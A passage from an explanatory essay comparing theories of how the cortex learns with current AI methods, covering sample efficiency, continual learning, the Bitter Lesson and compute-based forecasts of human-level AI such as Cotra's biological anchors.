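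The two groups of neurons received opposite signals at their dendrites, and when the researchers suppressed those signals, the mice failed to learn. If both groups had received the same signal, or if the mice had learned just as well with the signals suppressed, the experiment would have been strong evidence against the idea that neurons receive individual teaching signals. Harnett calls the result the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from signals specific to each neuron.

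This evidence is stronger than the evidence for any of the other theories, because the researchers both measured the signal and interfered with it while an animal was learning. But it doesn't show how the brain works out which signal to send. Max and colleagues also note that the task was very specific, and that nobody knows yet whether the result extends to ordinary learning.

It is also unsettled how feedback signals guide learning. Under backpropagation, the signal is an error that determines which way a connection changes and has little effect on the neuron's current activity. In target learning, feedback pushes the neuron's activity towards what higher areas require, and the connections then change to make that activity easier to reach. De Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2025), in *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex*, describe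 these as the two main competing theories and prefer target learning.

*Hierarchical Target Learning in the Mammalian Neocortex*, a preprint, supports the same view with recordings from pyramidal cells in the mouse prefrontal cortex. Input to the upper dendrites guided changes in connections on the lower ones. A model of these cells fitted target learning well but was hard to turn into backpropagation. The recordings came from brain tissue in a dish, so they don't show whether the cells do this when a mouse learns. Target learning would be wrong if feedback in a learning animal changed a neuron's connections while hardly affecting its activity.

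### Is there only one serious candidate?

O'Reilly says only his theory meets three criteria: the cortex's learning rule must approximate a method known to scale to human-level intelligence, known brain circuits must be able to carry it out, and its chemistry must be explained in detail. He thinks only backpropagation meets the first criterion, which rules out Hebbian learning. He rejects predictive coding because he doubts that the cortex's neurons, which are thoroughly interconnected, could keep predictions and errors in separate channels. He calls his conclusion "deliberately provocative".

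Max and colleagues have built a model with the separate channels that O'Reilly doubts. Although they published it two months before his paper, it counters much of his case. In their model, cells in the upper layers of the cortex carry errors and cells in the deeper layers carry representations of the world. The links between areas follow the measured wiring of the macaque visual cortex. Random noise in the neurons' activity helps the return connections learn suitable strengths, and the network learns continuously, with no separate phases.

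They tested it by having it imitate other networks of increasing depth, and it did about as well as an ordinary network trained by backpropagation. Two models that compute errors inside dendrites did worse once the errors had to cross more than two areas. This is a problem for those two models, but not for the finding that dendrites receive teaching signals.

Their model has weaknesses of its own. It learns badly if the error neurons differ even slightly from one another, and real neurons differ a lot. It doesn't use spikes, and Max and colleagues list negative errors among its unsolved problems. It could also be proved wrong, because it predicts that error neurons fall silent when the representation neurons beside them are near their maximum activity.

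This model lacks the chemical detail O'Reilly asks for, but his own theory isn't complete by that standard either, since Jang and colleagues write that the molecular basis of their result "is yet to be determined". His scaling argument is also incomplete, because the fact that backpropagation scales on computers doesn't prove that an approximation of it made of brain cells would. O'Reilly has simulated his theory on a range of cognitive tasks, but that is still a long way from human-level intelligence.

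Song and colleagues would reject the scaling criterion. The brain needs far fewer examples than backpropagation and is much less prone to overwriting old memories, so they see no reason to judge a theory of the brain by how closely it matches backpropagation. New theories also keep appearing. EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* describes one in which cortical neurons use local signals to learn patterns that unfold over time, such as speech and music. O'Reilly's theory is plausible and his experiment is promising, but his claim that the theory has no serious rivals is too strong.

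### Hawkins's columns

Jeff Hawkins asks what each part of the cortex learns, which is a different question from how it learns. In the usual account of vision, lower areas detect edges and higher areas combine them into objects. Hawkins thinks each of the many thousands of columns in the cortex learns models of whole objects.

A column learns a model of an object by linking what it senses to locations on the object. As a fingertip moves over a cup, its column receives the feel and location of the rim, then those of the handle. Connections strengthen between sensations and locations that occur together. Columns for the other fingers build their own models, and connections between columns allow them to identify the object that fits their combined input. That would explain why a whole hand can recognise a cup in one grasp while a single finger needs several touches.

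Hawkins's learning rule doesn't send errors through many layers, so O'Reilly's general objection to Hebbian learning applies to it. Hawkins could reply that the cortex has less need to send errors this way if each column can learn an object by itself.

His case rests mainly on simulations and on the similar anatomy that Mountcastle saw across the cortex. For a more direct test, researchers could record from touch areas while an animal explores a familiar object. If he is right, some neurons should respond to where the paw is on the object, even when the object moves relative to the body. If a thorough search found only neurons that respond to touch and limb position, the theory would lose its central mechanism.

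### What steers the cortex from outside

None of these rules determines what is worth learning. Dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn from reward, partly determines that. Dopamine neurons seem to follow the temporal difference method that impressed Legg, which is different from O'Reilly's rule despite the similar name. A dopamine neuron's firing rate signals whether an outcome is better or worse than expected, whereas in O'Reilly's theory the error exists only as a change in the activity of ordinary cortical neurons.

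Dopamine reaches large groups of neurons at once, so it can't signal each neuron's particular error. If the silent river disappointed the bear, the same signal would reach the connection for sound and the connection for smell. Harnett calls this kind of learning inefficient for that reason. Brains reduce the problem with eligibility traces, chemical marks that recently active connections keep for a while. A reward that arrives later changes only the marked connections. O'Reilly reviews evidence for such traces in the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, and more recently in the neocortex.

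The hippocampus can store a single event quickly, while the neocortex gradually learns what many events have in common. This division protects old knowledge, because a cortex that changed a lot after every event would keep overwriting what it had learned. Some hippocampal neurons can change their connections after very few experiences, guided by a trace that lasts several seconds, but these changes often fade.

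The hippocampus also seems to learn to anticipate rewards. Petrova (2026), in *Hippocampal neurons shift their activity backward in time to anticipate rewards*, describes a study in which mice learned a complex task. As they learned, activity linked to the reward appeared earlier and earlier, until it came before the reward. Temporal difference learning would produce a similar shift, as earlier events come to predict the reward.

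Rewards must ultimately depend on something the animal didn't have to learn. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to inform AI safety, divides it into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the learning subsystem consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies inborn drives such as hunger and avoiding pain.

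A toddler who tastes a biscuit for the first time shows how inborn circuits and the cortex could work together. The circuits react to the sugar, and the resulting signals train the cortex to recognise biscuits and plan how to get one. Evolution had to provide the reaction to sugar, but not knowledge of biscuits or of the cupboard where the parents keep them.

### Does 90% of the brain learn from scratch?

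In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume exists solely to run algorithms that learn from scratch. He means that these regions produce nothing useful at first and become useful only by learning during the animal's life. He includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and defines them broadly enough to cover the hippocampus and the amygdala.

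The figure depends more on an assumption about which regions learn from scratch than on measurement. The cortex with its wiring and the cerebellum together fill roughly nine-tenths of the brain, so the figure comes to about 90% if both learn from scratch, and far less if the cortex starts life with useful knowledge. Volume also doesn't measure importance, because the small steering subsystem could strongly influence what everything else learns.

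Byrnes's claim is also narrower than "nurture, not nature". These regions learn partly about the animal's own body, such as how to control a limb. And a region can change with experience without learning from scratch. For example, evolution could build a circuit that works from the start but has one setting that experience adjusts.

The similar structure across the neocortex supports Byrnes's view that the cortex learns from scratch, as do the rewired ferrets. Their auditory cortex could develop a map of visual angles, which would be odd if evolution had filled it with detailed knowledge of sound. Some animals walk within hours of birth, which seems to count against this view, but circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord could account for much of that ability, and Byrnes doesn't claim that those circuits learn from scratch.

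Critics reply that particular abilities end up in much the same places in different people, and often in related species, as though the layout were set in advance. Rewired areas also perform worse than the areas that normally do the work, so each area may be partly prepared for its usual role from the start. The poor recovery of many babies who have strokes also suggests this.

These facts limit what "from scratch" can mean, but they don't refute Byrnes. Visual areas could end up in the same place in everyone because the fibres from the eyes lead there. A learning system can also have a lot of inborn structure that makes some things easier to learn than others. Convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, are built to detect small local patterns and treat them alike wherever they appear. Their connection strengths still start out random, and an untrained network can't recognise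 anything.

Another objection is that a young brain produces rich patterns of activity before it has any experience, and that learning may largely consist of matching events to these existing patterns. But an untrained artificial network also contains many patterns, some of which turn out to be useful later. It would count against Byrnes if researchers found that the cortex's early patterns already carry specific, useful information about the world, such as the shape of a predator, and that the animal uses this information before it has had any chance to learn. They would have to show that the information was in the cortex and hadn't come from the brainstem, which is hard to do in a newborn animal.

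## Must AI learn as the cortex does to reach human level?

Byrnes bases his forecast about AI on the view that the cortex starts out knowing almost nothing, and that one learning procedure can turn it into the cortex of an engineer or a poet. If so, somebody could find a procedure of that kind. He doesn't think LLMs have one or ever will.

The usual reply is that companies have built machines that write, program and solve hard mathematical problems without knowing how the cortex learns, so they may not need to know it to reach human level. Much of the argument is about learning from little data and continuing to learn on the job, which people still do better than machines.

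### A method nobody has found

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues from the size of the genome. The genome is small, but it has to hold the plan for building a brain, and evolution changed that plan only a little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", and he thinks most of it is in the cortex, which repeats the same unit about 100 million times. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of that unit do, and have written only toy simulations from them. A correct and complete theory would let a programmer build something that could see, talk, reason and run a company. Nobody can do that yet, so at least one powerful learning method is still undiscovered.

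This is a good argument that the method exists, but it doesn't show that no other method would work. Byrnes says he won't argue in this post for his belief that LLMs can't reach human level. He does give an example that would prove him wrong. He thinks an LLM will never write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help.

One objection is that somebody would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes admits that discoveries of this sort are rare, but points out that nobody put wheels on suitcases for a very long time. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize, even though the proof might be short and elegant.

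Byrnes expects human-level AI to work like the cortex, but he doesn't think scientists must explain how the cortex learns before anyone can build it. He expects researchers experimenting with small models to discover the method, and they could do so without knowing that the cortex uses it. Something similar happened with temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, partly from psychologists' theories of how animals learn. Neuroscientists didn't notice until the 1990s that dopamine neurons seem to follow it. So even if AI must learn as the cortex does, it could arrive long before anyone understands the cortex.

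The history of AI counts against Hawkins's claim that we must explain how the cortex learns before machines can reach human level. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander lists the main steps towards LLMs, from neural networks in the 1950s, through modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer (the network design behind LLMs) in 2017, to models that reason step by step in 2024. The earliest step borrowed a rough idea of how nerve cells connect, but none depended on an explanation of cortical learning. The recent ones all use backpropagation, which the cortex may not use.

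Hawkins could reply that engineers have only done what was possible without an explanation, and will need one for the rest. That can't be ruled out, but it becomes less convincing each time engineers match another human ability without one.

### 100 million words and 11 trillion

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3, an LLM released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as the child heard.

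Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, treats this kind of efficiency as one definition of intelligence. He doubts that AI companies have made models much more efficient in recent years, and thinks they have mostly broadened and improved the data. If so, today's models do more than older ones largely because companies trained them on more data, which may run short. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* (2025) reports that companies will probably exhaust the supply of human-written data by the end of the decade.

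Karpathy has compared an LLM's training on text to a crude version of evolution, which would make it unfair to count the model's data and ignore the child's ancestors. But the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. Its 3 billion or so letters, at two bits each, would fit into about 750 megabytes. Llama 3's training text would take up roughly 60 terabytes, or 80,000 times as much. Evolution may have given children an excellent way of learning and some useful initial biases, but it can't have given them anywhere near as much information as the model's training text contains. Byrnes seems to be right on this point.

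Children also see and touch things. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest LLMs of the time got from text. But children born blind also learn to talk fluently, so the extra visual data can't be the whole explanation.

A better reply is that an LLM learns much more than a child does, including law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, so the fair question is how much text a network needs to learn what a child learns. The first BabyLM contest, in 2023, limited entrants to 100 million words of training text. The winning entry beat models trained on trillions of words on the contest's tests, which mainly covered grammar and simple understanding. It was an ordinary network that learned by backpropagation, although it was trained on the same text many times. So engineers can apparently close the grammar part of the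 gap without help from neuroscience. They haven't closed the rest, since none of these small models could hold a conversation as a 13-year-old can.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped introduce backpropagation, spent much of his career asking how the brain might do something like it. When he left Google in 2023, he said he now suspected that backpropagation was better than whatever the brain uses. He pointed out that LLMs of the time had at most about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain, yet contained far more knowledge than any one person has.

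Hinton's observation is compatible with the children's advantage, because he compared knowledge per connection, while the comparison with children concerns knowledge per word. A brain has a huge number of connections and rather few experiences to learn from, whereas an LLM has relatively few connections and a huge amount of text. Each may have a learning rule that suits its situation. If so, backpropagation could be the better rule for learning from a huge amount of text but the worse one for learning from a few experiences, as a new employee has to do in the first week of a job.

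In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen offers a more speculative explanation, that the brain's advantage comes from its size and the way it trains. He proposes that a brain resembles a network with far more connections than its data seem to require, and that it changes those connections in very large steps. Such a network would perform poorly until late in its training and memorise little, but would end up with a solution that works well in new situations. The idea came from an article about childhood amnesia, people's inability to remember their earliest years. Researchers could test it by training a very large network this way on about as much data as a child receives. If it worked, engineers would have closed the gap by changing the settings of a method they already have.

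### Unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI-3 games test efficiency in actions instead of words. When ARC Prize released them in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up in September.

In March the result looked like good evidence that LLMs lacked something essential for learning new rules. Six months later, that conclusion was hard to defend. Astra's connections presumably stayed fixed while it played, and it worked out each game from the record of what it had tried. If so, a machine can learn at least some things from few examples without changing its connections, whether by the cortex's rule or any other. Astra's score jumped to 99.9% when it could keep its private reasoning, which suggests that most of its remaining failures came from losing that reasoning and that it was already good at inferring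 rules.

But the comparison with human players counts only actions inside the games. Astra had already trained on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the result does not narrow the gap between 100 million words and 11 trillion. ARC Prize made some of the games public, so Astra's developer may also have trained it on thousands of similar puzzles. That would still be learning, but the slow kind that needs a lot of data. An unfamiliar kind of test, given soon after its designers announced it, would show better than another high score on this one whether Astra learns new tasks quickly or relied on such training.

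The learning also doesn't last. Astra has to work out the same rules from the beginning the next day unless somebody saves the record of the game and shows it to the model again.

### Learning that lasts

When a company finishes training an LLM, it freezes the model's connections before releasing it. A user can teach the model something during a conversation, but this doesn't change the connections. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes a panel of 24 researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2024 and 2025. The panel counted the inability to learn continuously among the fundamental shortcomings of AI systems, along with poor long-term planning and the lack of a humanlike memory for events.

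Companies freeze their models partly for practical reasons. If each customer's model learned separately, the company would have to maintain a different copy for every customer, test each copy for safety, and start again whenever it released a better model. Since new models come out every few months, there hasn't been much point in doing this. So the fact that these products don't learn continually doesn't prove that nobody knows how to make them do it.

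But there is also a technical problem. Learning something new tends to damage what the network already knew, as with the bear and the salmon. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published an experiment in which they taught a language model new facts and then tested it on questions it could answer before. When they let all its connections change, its score on the old questions fell by 89%.

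They then tried a model that has a large table of memory slots and consults only a few of them for each word. They changed only the slots that the model used heavily for the new facts and rarely for ordinary text. The model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by 11%. They chose the slots by adapting a formula that search engines use to find the words that distinguish one document from another, so this improvement did not come from studying the brain. The model was small by current standards, and it learned facts, which are easier to keep separate than skills.

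The next month, Google researchers presented Nested Learning, a method that took more inspiration from the brain. Different parts of the network change at different speeds, so some can pick up new information quickly while others preserve what the network learned earlier. This is a little like the division of labour between the hippocampus and the neocortex. Their test model, Hope, did better than a standard transformer at predicting text and at finding details in long documents. Neither result shows that a model could spend a year in a job and become good at it, the ability that matters most for the forecasts.

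Engineers may be able to manage without this ability for some jobs. A model can write notes and read them later, and it can read thousands of pages in seconds. That probably works well for learning a company's filing rules or a client's preferences. It works less well for skills such as judging when a customer is about to walk out, which a good salesperson learns by practice and can't fully write down.

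Byrnes sees a more fundamental problem than storage. In his view, LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which teaches them a great deal quickly but gives them no clear way to go beyond what people already know. He contrasts LLMs with deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and invented one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. An LLM that had never seen grammatical text wouldn't start producing it.

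That is surely true, but the comparison is unfair. The children had each other and badly wanted to communicate, whereas an LLM trained alone on ungrammatical text isn't rewarded for improving on it. A fairer comparison would be a group of networks rewarded for communicating successfully with one another. Researchers have run such experiments for about a decade, and the networks develop codes, although these are much simpler than any human language.

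Companies now train LLMs by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, as well as by imitation, and this can lead to results that nobody had written down. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses LLMs to propose programs and tests them automatically, had found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, known since 1969, needed 49. Byrnes would say that a computer can check such problems automatically but can't do the same for most of what a company founder does. He is right about the difference, so the question is how far trial and error can take a model when feedback is slow and ambiguous.

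### Computation or a better idea?

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the standard argument against looking for insights in the brain. Its main claim is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (quoted in Rogers, 2026, *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build in what people knew about the subject, but methods that relied on more computing power eventually worked better.

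Rogers distinguishes two readings of this. The hard reading is that scale is all you need. The soft reading is only that methods built around human knowledge have tended to perform worse than methods built around computation.

Only the hard reading counts against Byrnes. He doesn't want to program a computer with what people know about chess or grammar. If the cortex has one general procedure for learning almost anything, that procedure is the sort of general method Sutton recommends, and it would presumably also improve with more computing power. The soft reading is a warning against a different use of neuroscience, copying the many specialised details of particular brain areas in the hope of producing intelligence.

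It is also doubtful that LLMs clearly support Sutton's side. Rogers asks whose knowledge the lesson is about. Nobody programs the rules of French into an LLM, but the model learns from text that millions of people wrote, so it relies on human knowledge more heavily than any chess program did. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that he considers LLMs a dead end, because they imitate people and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. People often quote his essay in favour of scaling, but he agrees with Byrnes that LLMs are the wrong method. He doesn't conclude, however, that anyone has to study the cortex.

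### Would the brain help, and which part?

The claim that studying the brain helps AI research has the best historical support. The designers of early convolutional networks borrowed from neuroscientists' discoveries about the visual cortex. In the 2010s, DeepMind trained a network to play Atari games by storing its experiences and having it learn from them again later, an idea its designers linked to the hippocampus. In both cases the engineers needed only a rough idea from neuroscience and worked out the details themselves.

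Anything engineers still need to learn from the brain may lie outside the cortex. In his interview with Patel, Karpathy likened the transformer to cortical tissue, because both can learn from almost any kind of input. He compared the written reasoning of newer models to the work of the prefrontal cortex, and training by reward to the basal ganglia. He couldn't find an obvious counterpart to the hippocampus, or to several older structures involved in emotion and instinct. This is only an analogy, and a transformer could resemble the cortex in what it can do but differ completely in how efficiently it learns. But if Karpathy is roughly right, engineers already have a substitute for the part of the brain that Legg expected to be hardest, and much of what remains lies outside it.

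Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, also thinks the cortex's learning rule may matter less than people assume. In a 2016 paper with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, he argued that the brain trains itself towards many goals, which vary between areas and change as a child grows, whereas most of an LLM's training has a single goal, predicting the next word. If one inborn circuit made a baby look at faces and another rewarded it for following an adult's gaze, the baby would get useful lessons at the right age, even with an ordinary learning rule. On this account, a complete explanation of the cortex's learning rule could disappoint engineers, because the brain's ability to learn from little data would come largely from goals set outside the cortex.

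Researchers could test Marblestone's idea without understanding the whole brain. They could add a few such goals to a network's training, keep the learning rule and the data the same, and measure how much less data the network needs.

Some laboratories now have money to look for better methods based closely or loosely on the brain. Numenta launched the Thousand Brains Project in 2024, with support from the Gates Foundation, to build AI on Hawkins's theory of cortical columns. Flapping Airplanes, which started in January 2026 with $180 million, is looking for ways to train AI on much less data. Its founders treat the brain as evidence that such methods exist and don't intend to copy it closely. These investments are small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that Fortune (2025) described going into computing hardware, most of it for methods that already work. But investors can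 be wrong, and a method as simple as Byrnes expects might not take much money to find.

### How long would a new method take?

Alexander argues that needing a new basic method beyond LLMs wouldn't necessarily put human-level AI far away, although many people who think AI needs one conclude that it would. Modern deep learning appeared around 2010 and transformers in 2017, so a forecaster can use those dates to estimate how long the next advance of similar size will take.

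He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the field has gone T years since the last advance, the usual form of the rule gives

chance of still waiting after t more years = T / (T + t).

For an advance as big as transformers, T was 9 when Alexander wrote in 2026. The chance that such an advance has come is 25% when t is 3, in 2029, and 50% when t is 9, in 2035. The table adds the later dates, which Alexander doesn't give but which follow from the same formula.

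| Chance that the advance has come | As big as transformers (T = 9) | As big as deep learning (T = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2029 | 2031 |
| 50% | 2035 | 2042 |
| 75% | 2053 | 2074 |

Which column to use depends on how far one thinks LLMs are from the right approach to human-level AI. According to Alexander, LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, which points to the earlier dates. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which may require a bigger advance.

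Alexander is right that a missing method is no reason to rule out human-level AI in the next few years. But the formula also gives a 25% chance that the next advance comes after 2053, or after 2074 for the bigger advance, so it supports long timelines about as well as short ones. He thinks these dates are too late because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI will increasingly help them. A sceptic could call them too early, because the formula gives a date for the next advance of a certain size, which may not be the one AI needs. For example, people still had to invent the transformer after deep learning.

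Once somebody finds the method, Alexander expects it to spread quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. He also thinks laboratories have little reason to look for new methods while LLMs keep improving. If progress stalled, he expects they would try the proposals they already had, find one that worked after a few months of confusion, and resume progress. This is the weakest part of his argument, because it assumes that one of the proposals works. Byrnes points out that people have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for the cortex's method without finding it.

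Byrnes still expects brain-like AGI in "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, or between 2030 and 2050, though he says nobody knows. He reminds people with long timelines that GPT-4 came only five years after the first LLMs in 2018, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. He cites the Riemann hypothesis again in reply to people with short timelines. His range ends in 2050, which is also the LEAP experts' median date. Someone can therefore be certain that LLMs will never reach human level and still expect AGI sooner than many forecasters who have no such objection.

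He also expects superintelligence at most two years after the new method's first impressive results, with perhaps 30 person-years of work in between. One commenter on the post doubts this because LLMs took years of research to become as good as they are, even though, by the commenter's estimate, a guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of a modern one. The first version of a brain-like method would probably be inefficient too, and companies could combine it with LLMs long before they perfected it. The commenter's account seems more likely, since engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time. If so, a new method would give some warning, and forecasters who now rely on Byrnes's range would have a chance to update it.

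### What researchers expect

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom also asked their respondents which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let them choose several. Cognitive science was the most common choice at 48%, followed by algorithms from computational neuroscience and integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine modules for functions such as memory and planning) at 42% each. Forty percent chose artificial neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets. About a third chose methods that were still unknown.

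The three approaches that produced LLMs thus ranked below both cognitive science and neuroscience. The differences were small, and nobody yet knows which approach will contribute most overall. But the result is a reason to be cautious about experts' predictions of where the next advance will come from, including those of experts who now think neuroscience has nothing to offer.

The best-known recent figure comes from a survey that accompanied the AAAI panel. TechSpot reports that 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. Fortune presents this as support for LeCun, who had just said that scaling up LLMs wouldn't be enough. The respondents may disagree with him about much else, since someone who thinks an LLM needs only a better memory would give the same answer as someone who would abandon LLMs. They also answered before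 ARC-AGI-3 scores rose, and some may have changed their minds.

In its October 2026 poll, Cybernews asked the more useful question of whether AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. 52.4% said that it does and 19.4% considered current methods sufficient, while Playtech reports that another 26.2% thought current methods might be. Respondents were therefore almost evenly divided between those who were sure a breakthrough is necessary and those who at least doubted it. The difference between 76% and 52.4% is not evidence of a trend, because the two surveys had different questions and different respondents.

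A breakthrough could also come from outside neuroscience, and many researchers seem to expect that. The Decoder reports that 60% of respondents to the AAAI survey thought at least half of the methods needed for human-like reasoning would be symbolic. Symbolic methods use explicit rules and logical statements, and researchers developed them largely without reference to the brain.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Live Science that the basic problem with current approaches is that they all train "large feedforward circuits", in which signals pass through a fixed number of steps in one direction. Such a circuit has to be enormous to represent some simple concepts, so it needs vast amounts of data and still has gaps. For example, Russell said, ordinary players have beaten supposedly superhuman Go programs with strategies that a person would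 see through. Reasoning models partly escape this limit because they use their own output as input, and so can take as many steps as a problem requires. Even if that is not enough, engineers could answer Russell's objection without learning more about the cortex, because the objection comes from the theory of computation.

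## Can the brain's computing power give a date?

Forecasters can estimate a date for human-level AI from the amount of computation the brain does, without first explaining how the cortex works. They assume that a machine needs roughly that much computation to match a person and that computers improve at a steady rate, then work out when somebody will have enough. Forecasters have used this method since the 1980s, and their dates have ranged from 2010 to the middle of this century.

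### Moravec and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, because scientists understood its computations better than those of any other part of the brain. He estimated how fast a computer would have to run to do the retina's job and scaled that up to the whole brain, which gave about 10^13 operations a second. He then extended a graph of the speed of the most powerful computers and projected that they would reach 10^13 around 2010. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he gave that as the date for human-level AI.

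The inventor Ray Kurzweil also compared the speed of the brain with the growth of computing power. By about 2000, he and Legg were both predicting AGI in the late 2020s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In 1999, Moravec moved his own date to 2040.

One attraction of the method is that a big error in the estimate of the brain's speed has only a small effect on the date. On the trend Legg plotted in 2009, the fastest computers become about 100 times faster every ten years. If the brain were ten times as fast as Moravec thought, computers would match it only five years later.

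But the method predicts only when computers will be fast enough, and a human-level machine also needs software. By Legg's estimate, a good desktop PC was already fast enough in 2009, when nobody knew how to write a human-level program for it. Moravec and Kurzweil both considered the need for software. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, quotes Moravec's opinion that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI", and notes that Kurzweil wrote a whole chapter on software.

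### How fast is a brain?

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had also commissioned Muehlhauser's review. He is a philosopher by training, so he consulted more than 30 experts. He measured speed in FLOP (arithmetic operations) per second and compared four ways of estimating it.

The method Carlsmith trusts most is to estimate how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to do what the brain does. As a rough illustration, if the brain has 100 trillion connections, each carries one signal a second, and reproducing the effect of each signal takes ten FLOP, the model would need 10^15 FLOP per second. If each signal took 1,000 FLOP, it would need 10^17. Carlsmith considers estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 plausible.

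He also looked at estimates that, like Moravec's, start from a part of the brain that machines can partly imitate. He gives them less weight because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and nobody is sure what the visual cortex computes.

Physics suggests an upper limit on the brain's computing power. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit uses at least a certain amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, but he finds it unlikely that the true requirement is above the limits this method suggests. He hadn't checked his last method, which uses the amount of information that parts of the brain send each other.

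Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10^21. These are estimates of what would be sufficient, and a cleverer design might need much less. He also warned that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures, and that a computer needs enough memory and fast enough internal communication as well as speed. In 2020 a $10,000 chip could do about 10^14 FLOP per second, so about ten of them would have reached 10^15, but he said this didn't mean human-level AI was close.

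### Cotra's biological anchors

Running a trained AI system takes far less computation than training it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore asked how much computation it would take to train a system as capable as a brain, and when somebody could afford it.

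Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has published a guide to the model she released as a draft in 2020. She was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined as an AI model that, once many copies of it were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition is based on the AI's effect, it doesn't exactly match HLMI or any of the definitions of AGI.

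Cotra first estimated how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 methods. She used six biological anchors, which are quantities from biology that might guide the estimate, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that can learn from feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
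| Genome | A network as fast as a brain, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that needs 17 minutes to 12 days of experience per lesson | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with 12 days to 32 years per lesson | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

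She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. For these, the training cost is roughly

FLOP per second of experience × number of lessons × seconds of experience per lesson.

Cotra used Carlsmith's estimates to help choose the speed. She based the number of lessons on how much data networks of different sizes have needed in the past. The last quantity, the horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change improved the network or made it worse. The effect shows almost at once in a program that predicts the next word, but might take months to show in one that runs a company. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, since it could be anything from one second to a billion seconds.

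She then estimated how quickly the training would become affordable. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to grow quickly until 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

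A simplified calculation shows how these trends produce a date. With a halving time of 2.5 years for algorithms, the amount of computation available, adjusted for better algorithms, grows each year by a factor of

2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) ≈ 2.5.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, with about 10^23 FLOP. If training takes 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the middle of Cotra's range, the gap is a factor of 3 × 10^11. Growth of 2.5 times a year would close it in about 29 years, in 2049. This estimate leaves out the rapid growth she expected before 2025, which would make the date earlier, and the later limits on prices and spending, which would delay it.

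Cotra's full model, which uses the whole range of possible requirements, gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

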